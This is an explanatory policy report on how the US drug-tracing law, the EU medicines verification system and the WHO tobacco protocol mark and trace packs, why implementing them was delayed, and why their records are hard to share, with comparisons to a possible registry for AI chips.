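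Full track and trace would give a pack's location, but wholesalers would have to record every pack they receive and send. Aggregation would reduce the scanning, but it is optional today, and manufacturers would have to do it for all their products. Lawmakers would also have to change the rules on access, because companies own the data they generate and generally only they may see it. Wholesalers have reason to worry about wider access, since a complete record could show manufacturers which wholesalers resell medicines abroad.

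Recording each pack's route seems like more detail than authorities need to manage shortages, since regular reports of each wholesaler's stock by product would show where supplies were low. Route records would also add little protection against fakes, most of which turn up outside the legal supply chain, according to the Commission. Theft and diversion are better reasons to record the route, since the owner of a missing pallet would then know which codes to block.

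## How do the tobacco treaty and the EU tobacco rules trace a pack?

The tobacco treaty requires each member country to keep a record of every pack, including the market where the maker intends to sell it, and to answer other members' questions about it. The European Union goes further by requiring firms to report each movement and sale to a shared system of databases until the pack reaches a shop. Officials can search these records themselves.

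### The marking and the data behind it

Article 8 of the treaty, in the text attached to Vanuatu's ratification act, requires each party to set up a tracing system for all tobacco products made in or imported into its territory. Each party must require a unique, secure and non-removable marking, such as a code or stamp, on every pack and any outer packaging. The deadline is five years after the Protocol enters into force for that party for cigarettes, which here include rolling tobacco, and ten years for other products.

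The marking must give access to ten kinds of information. Four concern production: the date and place, the factory, the machine, and the shift or time. Two more are a description of the product and its intended retail market. The other four concern sale and movement: the first customer unconnected to the manufacturer (with the invoice, order number and payment records), any warehousing and shipping, any known later buyer, and the shipment's date, planned route, destination and consignee.

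The marking itself must include the date and place of manufacture, the factory, the product and, if the maker already knows it, the intended market. The rest of this information can be in a database that the marking links to. If the maker does not know the market when it marks the pack, the pack must show the destination in another way, for example with the words "Sales only allowed in" and the name of a country.

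Firms must record these data when they make the pack, first ship it or import it. The treaty requires them to record only "known" later purchasers, presumably because nobody can know at that point who the fourth buyer will be. Countries must extend their systems up to the point where firms have paid all duties and taxes, but each country decides whether to include wholesalers, transporters and retailers in the supply chain it controls. Ending the requirement there makes sense for protecting revenue, but it leaves a gap for diversion, because a trader can buy cigarettes on which a low tax has been paid in one country and smuggle them into another where the tax is high.

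### Licenses, customers and free zones

Nobody may make, import or export tobacco products, or the machines that make them, without a license or a similar official control. Governments only have to "endeavour" to license growers, transporters, wholesalers and retailers. An applicant should state its production capacity, its bank accounts, its intended market, and the serial numbers and locations of its machines. A licensed firm must also tell the authorities when it acquires or disposes of a machine, and an official must supervise the destruction of old ones. Without these rules, a factory could sell an old machine to someone who would use it to make packs without codes.

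Before doing business with a customer, firms must find out who it is, whether it has a license and where it plans to sell. They must keep checking afterward, and watch whether the quantities it buys match demand in that market. Suppose smokers in a small country buy 20 million packs a year and one distributor orders 60 million for sale there. Even if every code is valid and every record complete, the size of the order is evidence that most of the packs will go elsewhere. The seller must report evidence that a customer is breaking the rules, and the government may then add the customer to a list of blocked buyers.

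Payments must match the invoice in currency and amount and must go through a financial institution in the intended market. A distributor who claims to sell in a country would therefore need a bank there, which is harder to fake than a line on a form. Many of these duties apply only "where appropriate" or subject to national law, which lets a reluctant government do little.

Firms keep their records for at least four years. When goods leave for export, a licensed firm must be ready to tell the authorities the route, the recipient, the transporter, the expected arrival date and the intended market. If the shipment has not arrived by that date, officials in the two countries have a reason to exchange information.

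Free zones are areas that a country treats as outside its customs territory for import duties. Smugglers have used them both to move cigarettes and to make them, according to the treaty's preamble. Each party has three years to control tobacco manufacturing and trade in its free zones. It must also ban mixing tobacco with other goods in containers leaving a zone, which makes cigarettes harder to hide.

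### How one country queries another

The treaty provides for a "global information-sharing focal point" at its secretariat, through which officials in one country can ask for another country's tracing data. A working group of member countries set out the design in WHO FCTC's *Tracking and Tracing Systems, including the global information-sharing focal point (Article 8)* (2023). The focal point stores no national tracing data and only relays requests and replies, much as customs services already exchange information in smuggling investigations.

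The initial version is an encrypted messaging service with a library of code patterns, in which each country describes the format of its own codes. An official who finds an unfamiliar code can look up which country probably issued it, then send that country the code and any questions. An official there checks the national system and replies whether the code is valid and, if it is, includes the data linked to it. Only the two countries can read the messages, but the secretariat sees statistics such as the number of requests and the average reply time.

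A country may ask another for data only when it needs the data to detect or investigate illicit trade. The other country must not withhold information unreasonably, but it answers "in accordance with its national law", so its secrecy rules may limit the reply. The design also prevents a government from routinely monitoring another country's cigarette exports for anything unusual.

The working group described two possible upgrades. With the first, the software would recognize the code and pick the country to ask. This would take an estimated six months and $140,000. The second would connect the focal point directly to national systems, although an official in the replying country would still have to approve both the incoming request and the outgoing data. The group advised members to wait until half of them were sending and receiving requests before adopting the first upgrade, and until 70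 percent were before adopting the second. It argued that the messaging service already satisfies Article 8.

### Who issues the codes in the EU

The EU has the most developed regional system, based on Article 15 of Directive 2014/40/EU, the law on tobacco products. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/574* (2018) sets the technical rules, which cover all tobacco products made in the EU or imported for its market. Exports are included because some traders declare cigarettes for export and then sell them in the EU.

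In the EU, medicine makers generate their own serial numbers, but cigarette makers have to request theirs. Each country appoints an ID issuer, independent of the tobacco industry, to create the codes. For packs made in the EU, the issuer in the country of manufacture supplies the codes unless the country where the packs will be sold requires that its own issuer do so. For imports, the issuer in the destination country supplies the codes, and the packs must carry them before they enter the EU.

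The manufacturer tells the issuer which factory and machine will make the packs, what the product is, where it will be sold and what route it will take. The issuer has two working days to generate the codes. It must send them to the database before sending them to the manufacturer, so officials can see how many codes a factory has ordered, and for which market, before the packs are made. Each code has at most 50 characters and includes a serial number that is hard to guess. The manufacturer adds the date and hour of production. Unused codes expire after six months, which keeps factories from stockpiling them.

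On the packing line, the manufacturer checks that each pack's code is readable. A device from an independent supplier logs or films this check, and the manufacturer must keep the recording for nine months. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/448* (2023) amended the rules so that the device must also register any failure to mark a pack. The device is meant to stop the manufacturer from making packs without codes and selling them untaxed. Small producers had extra time to install the devices, and fully manual production is exempt.

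Packs also need a tamper-proof security feature with visible and invisible elements, which is part of a separate system under Article 16 of the Directive. The feature lets consumers and officials tell genuine packs from illicit ones, as the European Commission (2018) explains in its manual for the industry.

### Reporting movements and sales

When a factory in Poland makes a pack for sale there, it reports that it has applied the code and, if it uses aggregation, which carton, case and pallet hold the pack. The factory then reports the pallet's dispatch. The wholesaler reports when the pallet arrives, when it is broken up, and when each part is dispatched to a shop. The European Commission's list of messages also covers transfers between vehicles and deliveries by sales vans that set out before it is known how much each shop will take.

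Every factory, warehouse and shop has a code, and so do the firms that run them and the machines that make the cigarettes. A dispatch message therefore identifies a particular building.

The firm that holds the cigarettes reports their movements, and the firm that sells them reports the transaction. These may be different firms. The European Commission (2020) discussed wholesalers that sell to shops while another distributor makes the deliveries. Some of these wholesalers said they could not report their invoices because they did not know which packs had gone out. The Commission answered that the distributor should give them the codes, which it can easily extract from its dispatch message. Unlike the American drug law, the EU tobacco rules cover both ownership and location, but they require firms to exchange codes with one another.

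Firms have 24 hours to report an arrival or a sale. That limit drops to three hours on May 20, 2028. Until then, a missing arrival report means little for the first day, because the firm still has time to file it.

Tracking ends when a pack reaches the shop. Shops must register for a code, but the reporting duties apply only up to the last firm before them. Shopkeepers, unlike European pharmacists, therefore do not have to scan a pack at the counter or decommission its code. If a smuggler buys cigarettes from a Polish kiosk and drives them to Germany, the database will show an ordinary delivery to a Polish kiosk. Even the record of that delivery may be wrong or incomplete, since the Commission found in 2021 that data on movements to shops were among the system's weak points.

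### Primary and secondary repositories

Each manufacturer or importer hires an independent company to run a primary repository, which holds data only on that manufacturer's or importer's products. A single secondary repository holds a copy of all the data in the primary repositories. In June 2023 the Commission appointed Dentsu International Switzerland to run the secondary repository, according to the Public Health Agency of Sweden's *The traceability system for tobacco products*. Manufacturers and importers pay for both the primary and secondary repositories.

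A manufacturer reports to its own primary repository. A wholesaler may handle a dozen manufacturers' brands, so it sends its reports to a router, a service within the secondary repository that forwards the data to the correct primary repositories. The system must refuse messages with unregistered or duplicated codes and record each refusal. When goods are stolen, the firm must promptly deactivate their codes, but their earlier history stays on record.

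Officials mostly need the secondary repository, where one search covers every brand. New messages should appear there within a minute, and a standard type of query about recent data should take at most ten seconds. Officials can look up a pack's position in the supply chain, add up a firm's stocks, or set automatic alerts for abrupt changes in trade, duplicate codes and stolen goods. An inspector who is offline can use downloaded files to decode a pack's factory and intended market. According to EUbusiness's guide, only public authorities and approved auditors have access to the records, so competitors cannot browse them.

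### A pack for country A turns up in country B

Suppose customs officers in country B stop a truck with 50,000 packs of a well-known brand, all marked for sale in country A. Both countries have joined the treaty, and the factory is in A. The table shows the queries the officers would make.

| Query | Where they look | What the answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| What does the marking contain? | The packs | The factory, date, product and intended market |
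| Did anyone import these packs lawfully? | B's own system | If there is no record, the packs probably came in illegally |
| Which country issued the codes? | The focal point's library of patterns | Whom to ask, in this case A |
| Are the codes valid? | A, through the focal point | If not, the packs are probably fakes. If so, they are either genuine or carry copied codes |
| Who was the first customer, and where was the shipment going? | A, in the same message | The buyer, invoice, payment, planned route and consignee |
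| Who had the packs after that? | A, in a follow-up message | The last known buyer or warehouse |
| Did anyone pay duty on them or declare them for export? | A's customs or tax authority | Whether the packs left the taxed market or avoided tax altogether |

The tracing data may not be enough to answer the last query. The treaty has separate rules for sharing enforcement information, including licensing records and records of payment for imports and exports, according to WHO FCTC's *The Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (2018).

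If A names a distributor as the first customer and knows of no later buyer, investigators know whom to question, but they can't yet tell whether he is guilty. A thief may have stolen the packs from his warehouse, or he may have sold them to a small trader whom A's system does not cover. Investigators can learn more by comparing all 50,000 codes. If the packs all left the factory in one shipment to the distributor, somebody diverted the load in bulk. If they passed through hundreds of shops over several months, smugglers probably bought them at retail and pooled them.

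The inquiry takes longer if the factory is in a third country, C. The code leads the officers to C, which can tell them that the packs were meant for a consignee in A, but they still have to ask A whether the packs arrived. If A has no record of the import, the packs disappeared on the way, perhaps in a free zone. If A did record it, somebody diverted the packs after they entered A. WHO FCTC's *Collection of Information on Tracking and Tracing Systems* reports that many parties do not collect all the data Article 8 lists, so a query may also go unanswered.

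If A is Poland and B is Germany, the German officers don't need to use the library or contact Warsaw. They scan a pack with an inspection app, and the secondary repository shows its factory, its buyers and every warehouse that reported it. If the records show the pallet arriving at a wholesaler in Poznań but never leaving, that wholesaler has to explain how the packs got onto a truck in Germany.

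### Why the intended market matters

Cigarette records include the intended market, which officials can compare with the place where they find a pack. A truckload in the wrong country is evidence of diversion even if the tobacco is genuine and every code is valid. American medicine records contain no intended market. The EU's medicines hub stores one, but parallel traders may lawfully sell the medicine elsewhere.

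This makes tobacco the closest of the three precedents for AI chips, since export controls also govern where genuine goods end up. A chip's record could likewise list a permitted destination, and an inspector who found the chip elsewhere would not need to prove that anything about the chip was false.

The intended-market field contains only what the manufacturer declared, and a dishonest manufacturer or distributor can declare any country. The record doesn't change when a truck crosses a border unreported, so somebody still has to find the goods. The rule on matching supply to demand partly makes up for this, because an implausibly large order can expose a false destination before anyone has seized a pack. The field also doesn't identify the buyer, so it would not reveal a forbidden buyer in a permitted country.

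### Countries that have not joined

Under the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a protocol binds only the countries that join it, and only parties to the Convention may join. The Protocol allows no reservations, so countries that join must accept the whole text. After their first two years, they can give notice at any time and leave a year later.

A country that has not joined the Protocol has no duty under it to mark packs, license factories or control its free zones. If country A in the example had not joined, the officers in B could still read the packs, but A would not have to tell them who bought the shipment. B's officers could ask A's customs service for help under another agreement, if the two countries had one. Smugglers can also use a non-member's territory when the factory is in a member country. The maker lawfully exports the cigarettes to a free zone in the non-member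 country, with complete records up to that point, but the next buyer does not report to anyone.

The EU can impose some duties on foreign factories by controlling access to its market. Importers must register the factories and their machines, and packs must carry EU codes before they cross the border. Some territories outside the EU adopt its rules by agreement. Gibraltar began applying an adapted version in July 2026 under the Government of Gibraltar's *Tobacco Products (Traceability and Security Features) Regulations 2026* (2026), following a treaty with the EU. Neither method covers a factory that has no lawful sales to the EU and whose government has not agreed to the rules. Its cigarettes may still be smuggled into the EU without codes that officers could look up.

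## Why did full operation take longer than the laws planned?

None of the three regimes is fully operational yet. In the United States, the FDA has repeatedly postponed the requirement to trace each package, and small pharmacies are still exempt from it. The EU medicines system started on schedule, but for years pharmacists in some countries could dispense a pack even if it set off an alert. Many parties to the tobacco treaty still don't put a unique code on every pack.

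### Planned and actual dates

| Step | Planned date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US: makers exchange records of each package | November 27, 2023 | Exemption ended May 27, 2025 |
| US: wholesalers do the same | November 27, 2023 | Exemption ended August 27, 2025 |
| US: large pharmacies do the same | November 27, 2023 | Exemption ended November 27, 2025 |
| US: small pharmacies do the same | November 27, 2023 | Exempt until November 27, 2027 |
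| EU medicines: most countries start checking codes | February 9, 2019 | Started on time, but six countries still let pharmacists override alerts in March 2024 |
| EU medicines: Greece and Italy join | By February 9, 2025 | Greece joined in 2025, Italy in 2026 |
| Tobacco treaty: entry into force | No fixed date; adopted in November 2012 | September 2018 |
| Tobacco treaty: first parties trace cigarettes | September 2023 | In 2025, about 29 of 69 parties reported unique codes on packs |

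Congress passed the American law in November 2013 and planned a ten-year transition. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Stakeholder Requirements* (2014) says makers had until November 2017 to put a code on each package. The industry had until November 2023 to start exchanging package-level records electronically. Three months before the 2023 deadline, FDA announced a one-year "stabilization period" during which it would not enforce the new requirements. In October 2024 it granted further exemptions, which FDA's *Waivers and Exemptions Beyond the Stabilization Period* lists with a different end date for each type of company.

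In June 2024, FDA separately exempted small pharmacies until November 2026, and on August 6, 2026 it extended the exemption by a year, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief*. FDA determines size by the number of full-time pharmacists and technicians across the whole company, so a pharmacy with four staff counts as large if it belongs to a national chain.

Companies were not necessarily all ready when their exemptions ended. Manufacturers were mostly ready by May 2025, according to RAPS's *Manufacturers largely met May DSCSA deadline without major issues, experts say*, an article from a society of regulatory professionals. Eglovitch (2025), in *Most distributors met DSCSA requirements by August deadline*, reported that most wholesalers were ready too. The evidence on large pharmacies is less reassuring. NADDI's *Are Dispensers Ready for DSCSA?* (2025), from an association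 of drug diversion investigators, warned just before the pharmacies' deadline that gaps remained.

In the EU, much of the wait came before the start date. Lawmakers adopted the Directive in June 2011, but the Commission did not publish the detailed rules until February 9, 2016, more than four and a half years later. The duties began exactly three years after that. Belgium, Greece and Italy could take extra time because they already had their own systems. Belgium still joined in 2019, while Queirós's slides list Italy only under 2026, after its deadline.

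The EU's stabilization period worked differently from the American one. Pharmacists had to scan packs from the first day. To keep false alerts from holding up genuine medicines, the organization that runs the hub promoted a period in which pharmacists could dispense a pack that had failed the scan if they examined the packaging carefully. It extended this period several times. Five years after the start, six countries still allowed the practice, according to the European Commission's 2024 review. A fake in a convincing carton could therefore set off an alert and still reach a patient.

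The tobacco treaty could not enter into force until 40 parties had ratified it, which took almost six years. Each party also has its own five-year deadline for putting codes on cigarettes, so some countries without codes are not late yet. A country that joined in 2022, for example, has until 2027.

### How many firms and countries take part?

The European Commission counted the users connected to the EU medicines system at the end of 2022 and again in March 2024. The percentages below are calculated from those counts, which exclude Greece and Italy.

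| Type of user | Connected, end of 2022 | Connected, March 2024 | Not connected, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacies | 96.6% | 99.99% | 6 |
| Wholesalers | 99.7% | 99.98% | 1 |
| Hospitals and other healthcare institutions | 85.9% | 89.5% | 760 |
| Doctors who dispense medicines | 93.6% | 93.4% | 58 |
| Other users who decommission packs | 87.9% | 86.4% | 60 |

By the Commission's count, only six pharmacies remained unconnected, though its summary still lists unconnected pharmacies as one reason the system was incomplete. The larger problem was that connected users did not always scan packs. In September 2023, pharmacies and other users failed to decommission 26 percent of the packs that carried codes. By December 2025 they were decommissioning about 90 percent, but at that rate they would still miss around a billion of the roughly 10 billion packs the system handles each year.

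For tobacco, the best evidence comes from the countries' own reports, which the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Global progress in implementation of the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade* (2025) summarizes. Of the 69 parties that had to report in 2025, 46 did. Of those 46, 70 percent mark cigarette packs in some way, and 91 percent of those that do include a unique code for each pack. That is about 29 parties, or 63 percent of those that reported but only 42 percent of all 69. Some of the 23 parties that did not report may also use codes, though a government with a working system would have little reason not to report it.

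A unique code also doesn't track a pack by itself, because a country can print numbered tax stamps without recording where any pack goes. Only 56 percent of the countries with markings apply them to cigarettes made for export, although some of the others may not export any. Leaving exports unmarked is a serious omission because false export declarations are so useful to smugglers. Licensing is more common than unique codes, and 80 percent of reporting parties require a license to make cigarettes. Fewer require firms to monitor their customers. Only 41 percent require firms to check that the quantities they sell match demand in the market, and 35 percent require them to report customers who break the rules.

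### Was it too expensive for small firms?

Small pharmacies told FDA that they lacked the time, money and staff to build the necessary systems and set up arrangements with their suppliers, according to FDA's *Drug Supply Chain Security Act Exemptions* (2024). This is plausible because a pharmacy with three employees needs a scanner, software and someone who understands the data files, much as one with 25 employees does, but has fewer sales to pay for them. The size of the burden is still unclear because FDA is only now collecting evidence on it.

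The European figures suggest that the cost depends heavily on the design. In March 2024, 116,311 pharmacies were connected, even though many of them must be small. Each connects to a single national repository, and the companies that hold the marketing rights to the medicines pay for the repositories. The pharmacies still have to scan every pack, but that mainly takes staff time. An American pharmacy has to handle records from every supplier it uses.

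Staff time is the main obstacle in hospitals, which may explain why 760 institutions were still unconnected when almost every pharmacy had joined. At five seconds a pack, a hospital that dispenses 2,000 packs a day would need almost three hours of staff time daily.

Money is a different sort of obstacle for the tobacco treaty, because governments must pay for much of the work before they can make firms comply. Mauritius, Nigeria and Togo told the WHO FCTC Secretariat that they lacked funds, equipment or working tracing systems. Only a third of reporting parties had received technical assistance. But Norway, which can afford a tracing system, was among the countries that reported gaps in their laws, and Benin, Costa Rica and Uruguay blamed political or institutional problems such as low priority and weak leadership. Ecuador, Gabon and Kenya also reported interference by the tobacco industry.

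### FDA's survey of small pharmacies

The American law requires FDA to hire an independent consulting firm to find out whether pharmacies with 25 or fewer full-time employees can trace packages electronically. According to FDA's *Small Dispensers Assessment Under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), the firm must ask whether these pharmacies can obtain the hardware and software, whether buying, installing and maintaining them would be prohibitively expensive, and whether they would fit into the way the pharmacies do business.

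FDA first proposed the survey in March 2024, four months after small pharmacies were supposed to start tracing packages. It expected 200 completed questionnaires. Two trade associations objected, and one pointed out that 200 was only about 1 percent of the country's independent pharmacies, too few to judge the costs. FDA then raised the number of planned invitations to 18,430, from which it expected 922 completed questionnaires.

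The survey opened in August 2026, with answers due by September 22. It has up to 41 questions about staff and other resources, costs and data problems, according to Morris & Dickson's *FDA Provides a Little Breathing Room for Small Dispensers*, a wholesaler's guide for its customers. FDA expected each pharmacy to need about two hours to complete it. NCPA, the independent pharmacies' trade association, reports in *Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026) that more than 500 pharmacies and other small dispensers responded. That is far more than 200 but probably well short of 922, and only about 3 percent of the number FDA planned to invite.

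The respondents may not be typical. Pharmacy owners who find the rules expensive have a reason to respond, because the results could bring them more time or a waiver. Owners with no staff to spare may find tracing hardest but not have two hours for a questionnaire. Wholesalers, consultants and software companies can also answer on a pharmacy's behalf, and companies that sell tracing software have an interest in how affordable it appears.

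FDA replied to its critics that it wants to understand pharmacies' experiences and that a few dozen answers are usually enough to bring out the main themes. It does not plan to calculate margins of error. A few dozen answers should be enough to identify the obstacles, but they are a weak basis for deciding whether tracing is prohibitively expensive for small pharmacies in general, because that depends on how many face high costs and how high those costs are.

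According to ArentFox Schiff, FDA has 30 days after receiving the final assessment to publish it for comment and 180 days to hold a public meeting. It must then consider the results when it offers small pharmacies other ways to comply, including later deadlines and waivers for undue economic hardship. If the assessment arrives after May 31, 2027, FDA could lawfully hold the meeting after the current exemption has expired. FDA would then find it hard to avoid another extension, because it would otherwise have to enforce the rules before it finished discussing whether small pharmacies could follow them.

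### Waiting for suppliers and for rules

An American drug wholesaler cannot comply on its own, because it needs records from the makers. At an industry meeting in August 2024, a distributor told FDA that shortages would follow because makers were not sending him the data (Eglovitch, 2024). The same article, *FDA officials resist calls to further delay DSCSA enforcement*, quoted Dave Mason, who led serialization work at the drug maker Novartis. He estimated that 25 to 30 percent of the industry was not ready and was not sending package-level data.

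If a quarter of makers send no data, a wholesaler that buys from 400 makers has no records from about 100 of them to pass on to pharmacies, however good its own software is. This explains why FDA ended the 2025 exemptions in the order in which medicines travel, first for makers, then for wholesalers, then for large pharmacies. Wholesalers had three months to work with makers' data before their own deadline, and large pharmacies had another three months.

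The EU avoided most of this dependence by having each firm connect to a repository. A pharmacist can scan a pack even if the wholesaler that delivered it is offline, although the manufacturer must have uploaded the code. If each firm reported separately to a register of AI chips, the register would have the same advantage, since a reseller could report a purchase even if its supplier had not reported the sale.

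FDA's delay in issuing rules is a weaker explanation. Congress had told FDA to set up a waiver process by November 2015. FDA finalized it in August 2023, according to RAPS's *FDA grants small dispensers two-year delay for DSCSA tracking rules*, less than four months before companies had to trace packages. The guidance that recommends EPCIS for package-level records also dates from 2023. But in a 2021 industry survey, half of makers and distributors said they were already exchanging EPCIS data with each other.

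The same survey found no such exchange between distributors and pharmacies. Pharmacies had more reason to wait for FDA, because the 2023 guidance accepted email and web portals, which are cheaper than a direct connection. A pharmacy that bought a full system in 2021 might have paid for more than it needed.

Software contracts also slowed the European system. The organizations that run the repositories represent drug makers, wholesalers and pharmacies, and they hire outside companies to supply the software. The European Commission found that these contracts did not guarantee quick changes, and that the commercial relationship with the suppliers had delayed new tools.

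### Did the authorities enforce the rules?

FDA made it easy not to comply. Companies did not have to apply for the 2024 exemptions or tell FDA they were using them, so the agency had no list of firms that were behind. To qualify, makers and wholesalers had to have connected their systems to those of their direct trading partners or documented their efforts to do so, but nobody checked this in advance. The exemption for small pharmacies is also automatic.

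FDA still enforces older duties that the exemptions leave in place. On April 1, 2026, it sent a warning letter to Pure Indulgence Aesthetics, which counted as a dispenser under the Act. The company could not show that it bought only from authorized partners, and some of its products lacked the required identifier. ArentFox Schiff takes the letter as a sign that FDA is willing to enforce the rest of the law. One letter is slim evidence of that, but it shows that a small business can receive a warning over tracing rules even while exempt from package-level records.

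In Europe, pressure from the authorities seems to have worked on pharmacies. At the end of 2022, 3,967 of them were still unconnected. The European Commission urged national governments to make them comply and credits this with the progress in 2023. Since the technology had not changed much, many of these pharmacies could presumably have joined earlier. Hospitals have been harder to connect, and the number still unconnected fell only from 1,049 to 760 over the same period. After the one-time project of connecting, hospital staff also have to scan every pack, which adds work each day.

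Decommissioning is harder to enforce than connection. An official can see from a list which pharmacies have no account, but to prove that a pharmacist skipped a scan, the official needs to know what the pharmacy sold. The pharmacy's purchases would provide an estimate. A pharmacy that bought 60,000 packs in a year and decommissioned 40,000 would need to explain the difference, since it is unlikely to have 20,000 packs on its shelves. National repositories do not hold purchase data, so the official would have to ask the pharmacy or its wholesalers.

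### Did the extra time help?

FDA's main argument for delay was that enforcing the law on schedule might keep patients from getting their medicines. Because wholesalers must refuse medicines that come without records, a missing or faulty file can hold up a truckload of genuine drugs. If Mason's estimate was right, strict enforcement in November 2024 could have blocked products from at least a quarter of the industry. Both lawmakers and companies asked FDA to delay enforcement for this reason.

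Fear of shortages cannot explain every delay. The tobacco treaty has been at least as slow as the medicine laws, even though nobody needs to protect smokers from a cigarette shortage. A regime can also stall because governments lack money or political interest.

HDA, the wholesalers' association, surveyed its members in June 2025 and found that the median rate of accurate data exchange for individual items was 98.5 percent, which its president credited to FDA's extension, according to Eglovitch. HDA's members benefited from the extension, and the survey cannot show how accurate their data would have been without it. Even so, that rate would leave 15,000 packages in every million with faulty records, enough to suggest that an earlier start would have caused real disruption.

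The case against delay is that a company loses its reason to invest if it expects the deadline to move. At a meeting late in the stabilization year, Mason said that progress had been "very slight". Leigh Verbois, the FDA official in charge of drug supply security, answered that there had been some, and a representative of the chain drugstores called the year helpful. FDA's officials insisted on the November 2024 date at that meeting, but about six weeks later the agency announced the new exemptions. A company that had believed FDA and hurried to finish had therefore spent its money earlier than a competitor that had correctly expected another delay.

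The 2025 deadlines went better than the 2024 one. FDA had set separate dates for makers, wholesalers and large pharmacies, and had limited the exemptions to companies that were at least trying to connect. Companies also had more time, so it is impossible to tell how much these changes helped. Small pharmacies, those whose owner has 25 or fewer pharmacists and technicians, are exempt until November 2027 even if they have done nothing to prepare.

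## Why have the records been hard to share and combine?

Even firms and governments with working systems struggle to combine their records. Some files don't match the goods, and accurate records often stay with the company or country that created them. The tobacco treaty has had a channel for exchanging tracing data between countries since 2023, but there is no public evidence of how much customs officers use it.

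### When the records do not match the goods

Suppose an American medicine maker records the serial numbers of 48 bottles as they go into a case. Bottle 58K2 has a torn label, so a worker swaps it for bottle 91PD but forgets to update the record. The maker then sends the wholesaler a file that still lists 58K2. The wholesaler scans the code on the sealed case, finds that it matches the file, and accepts the delivery.

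Nobody notices the mistake until someone opens the case to fill a pharmacy's order. Bottle 91PD is genuine, but the wholesaler has no record of buying it, so in the records it looks the same as a bottle that a thief has slipped into the warehouse. The wholesaler has to set it aside until the maker corrects the file. The records also show that the wholesaler owns 58K2, which never left the factory. If somebody takes that bottle from the maker's scrap bin and sells it, an investigator who follows the records will go to the wholesaler instead of the maker.

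Other mistakes stop a shipment at the dock, for example when the maker sends the file late, to the wrong address or not at all. A common data standard such as EPCIS prevents only some of these problems, since a file can follow the standard and still list the wrong bottles.

In Europe, a mismatch triggers an alert when someone scans the pack. In its 2024 review, the European Commission lists three main causes of false alerts: mistakes in the data that makers upload, scanner problems and decommissioning the same pack twice.

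A missing upload can do the most damage because it affects many packs at once. If a maker ships 10,000 packs and their codes never reach the German repository, that one mistake can cause 10,000 alerts. GMP Compliance's *Safety Features*, an industry notice about the system's launch, recommends that makers verify the upload before shipping and scan sample packs before releasing the batch. They should also wait for the hub to confirm that it has passed the data on to the national repositories. Otherwise, a maker may see that the hub has accepted its file and wrongly assume that pharmacists can already check the packs. A wrong batch number or expiry date can also set off an alert.

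If a scanner drops or changes one character, the repository finds no matching code, just as it would for a crude fake. Double decommissioning, where someone tries to mark the same pack as used twice, looks more like a copied code. For example, a hospital might scan a pack on delivery and again on opening it, and the second scan fails. The repository's log usually helps to explain such cases, since two scans from the same hospital suggest a mistake, while scans in Cologne and Vienna suggest a copy.

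Somebody has to investigate each alert, which takes time. When the system started, makers in Germany had seven business days to check an alert, according to GMP Compliance. After that, the alert went automatically to the authorities as a suspected falsification, so a maker that was slow to find its own upload mistake could face an official case.

False alerts have become less common since then, but pharmacists who distrust the alerts still skip scans, so bad data from manufacturers lead to missing data from pharmacies.

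Countries also follow up alerts in different ways. Estonia, for example, built its own system for managing them. National authorities use different procedures to decide when an alert counts as a suspected or confirmed falsification, and nobody keeps a central file of all the cases. The European Commission therefore could not combine the national figures or tell whether falsification was rising or falling, even if each country understood its own cases well.

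### Traces that cross a border or a company

All 19 national authorities that answered a survey for the European Commission's review use the medicine repositories in their investigations. EU law entitles them to a full audit trail, which should let them trace a pack's history beyond their own borders. The Commission found that this trail is "not immediately available" in practice, which it blames on the system's two-tier structure of national repositories and a central hub.

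When the copied code 4TQ9 sets off an alert in Vienna, the Austrian repository shows that someone has already used it. The log naming the pharmacy in Cologne is presumably in Germany, so Austrian investigators need German help. A few days' wait may not matter much for a single carton.

The wait matters more if a counterfeiter copies 600 codes and sells 100 fakes in each of six countries. Each national authority would see only a small cluster of alerts. If the same parallel trader had scanned all 600 genuine packs before repackaging them, that would be an excellent lead, but investigators would find it only by combining the logs.

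National authorities and the industry nevertheless told the Commission that the two-tier structure works and is appropriate. Both findings can be true, because checking a pack only requires the system to pass on a query and return the code's status, which it does instantly, while investigators need the history behind that status.

In the United States, traces break between companies, because an investigator working back from the pharmacy needs an answer from every past owner. If one owner doesn't answer, serial numbers let her also start with the maker, which should know who first bought bottle 58K2, and work forward until the two halves of the trace meet. This was much harder when companies recorded only lots, since a maker might have sold the same lot to dozens of wholesalers. Even with serial numbers, if two companies in a row don't answer, she can't tell whether the first sold the bottle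 to the second or to someone in between.

Small error rates add up along the supply chain. Suppose each sale has a 98.5 percent chance of leaving accurate records, in line with the median that wholesalers reported in 2025, and the errors are independent. A bottle then has a 95.6 percent chance of having a complete trail after three sales and a 92.7 percent chance after five. An investigator tracing one suspect bottle would still probably succeed, but if a million bottles were each sold three times, about 44,000 of them would have a gap in their records.

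### The tobacco focal point since its launch

The tobacco treaty's secretariat launched the focal point, a messaging service for tracing requests between countries, on September 26, 2023. During a pilot phase, only members of the working group that designed the service could use it, and participation was voluntary.

In February 2024, the treaty's members agreed that this service was enough to meet their legal duty. Their decision, the Meeting of the Parties' *Global information-sharing focal point* (2024), invited each government to submit the pattern of its codes and to name administrators, who would then give other officials access. The secretariat improved the service after the pilot and sent the formal invitation in 2025. The Convention Secretariat's progress report from that July, *Global information-sharing focal point* (2025), reported that countries were still choosing their administrators.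 The secretariat therefore had no usage statistics or user feedback to report 22 months after the launch.

Members took no decision on the focal point when they met in Geneva in November 2025. The secretariat had asked them only to note its report. A committee noted it and closed the item, according to the Meeting of the Parties' *Journal No. 3* (2025), an unofficial record of the session.

The members did agree to keep paying for the service. The Meeting of the Parties' *Workplan and Budget for the financial period 2026–2027* (2025) allots $150,000 to maintaining it, half of it from voluntary contributions. That is slightly more than the estimated cost of the first upgrade, so cost is probably not the main obstacle to upgrading. The secretariat must also prepare a report on the service's use for the members' next session.

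The Meeting of the Parties also adopted a decision, *Information sharing in relation to seizures by individual Parties* (2025), which asks the secretariat to work with the World Customs Organization and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime to find out what seizure data their databases already contain. The data are to exclude names and should cover, where appropriate, the date, place, weight and value of each seizure and the brand of the cigarettes. The list does not include pack codes, so two countries could learn that they had both seized the same brand in the same month, but not whether the packs came from the same shipment.

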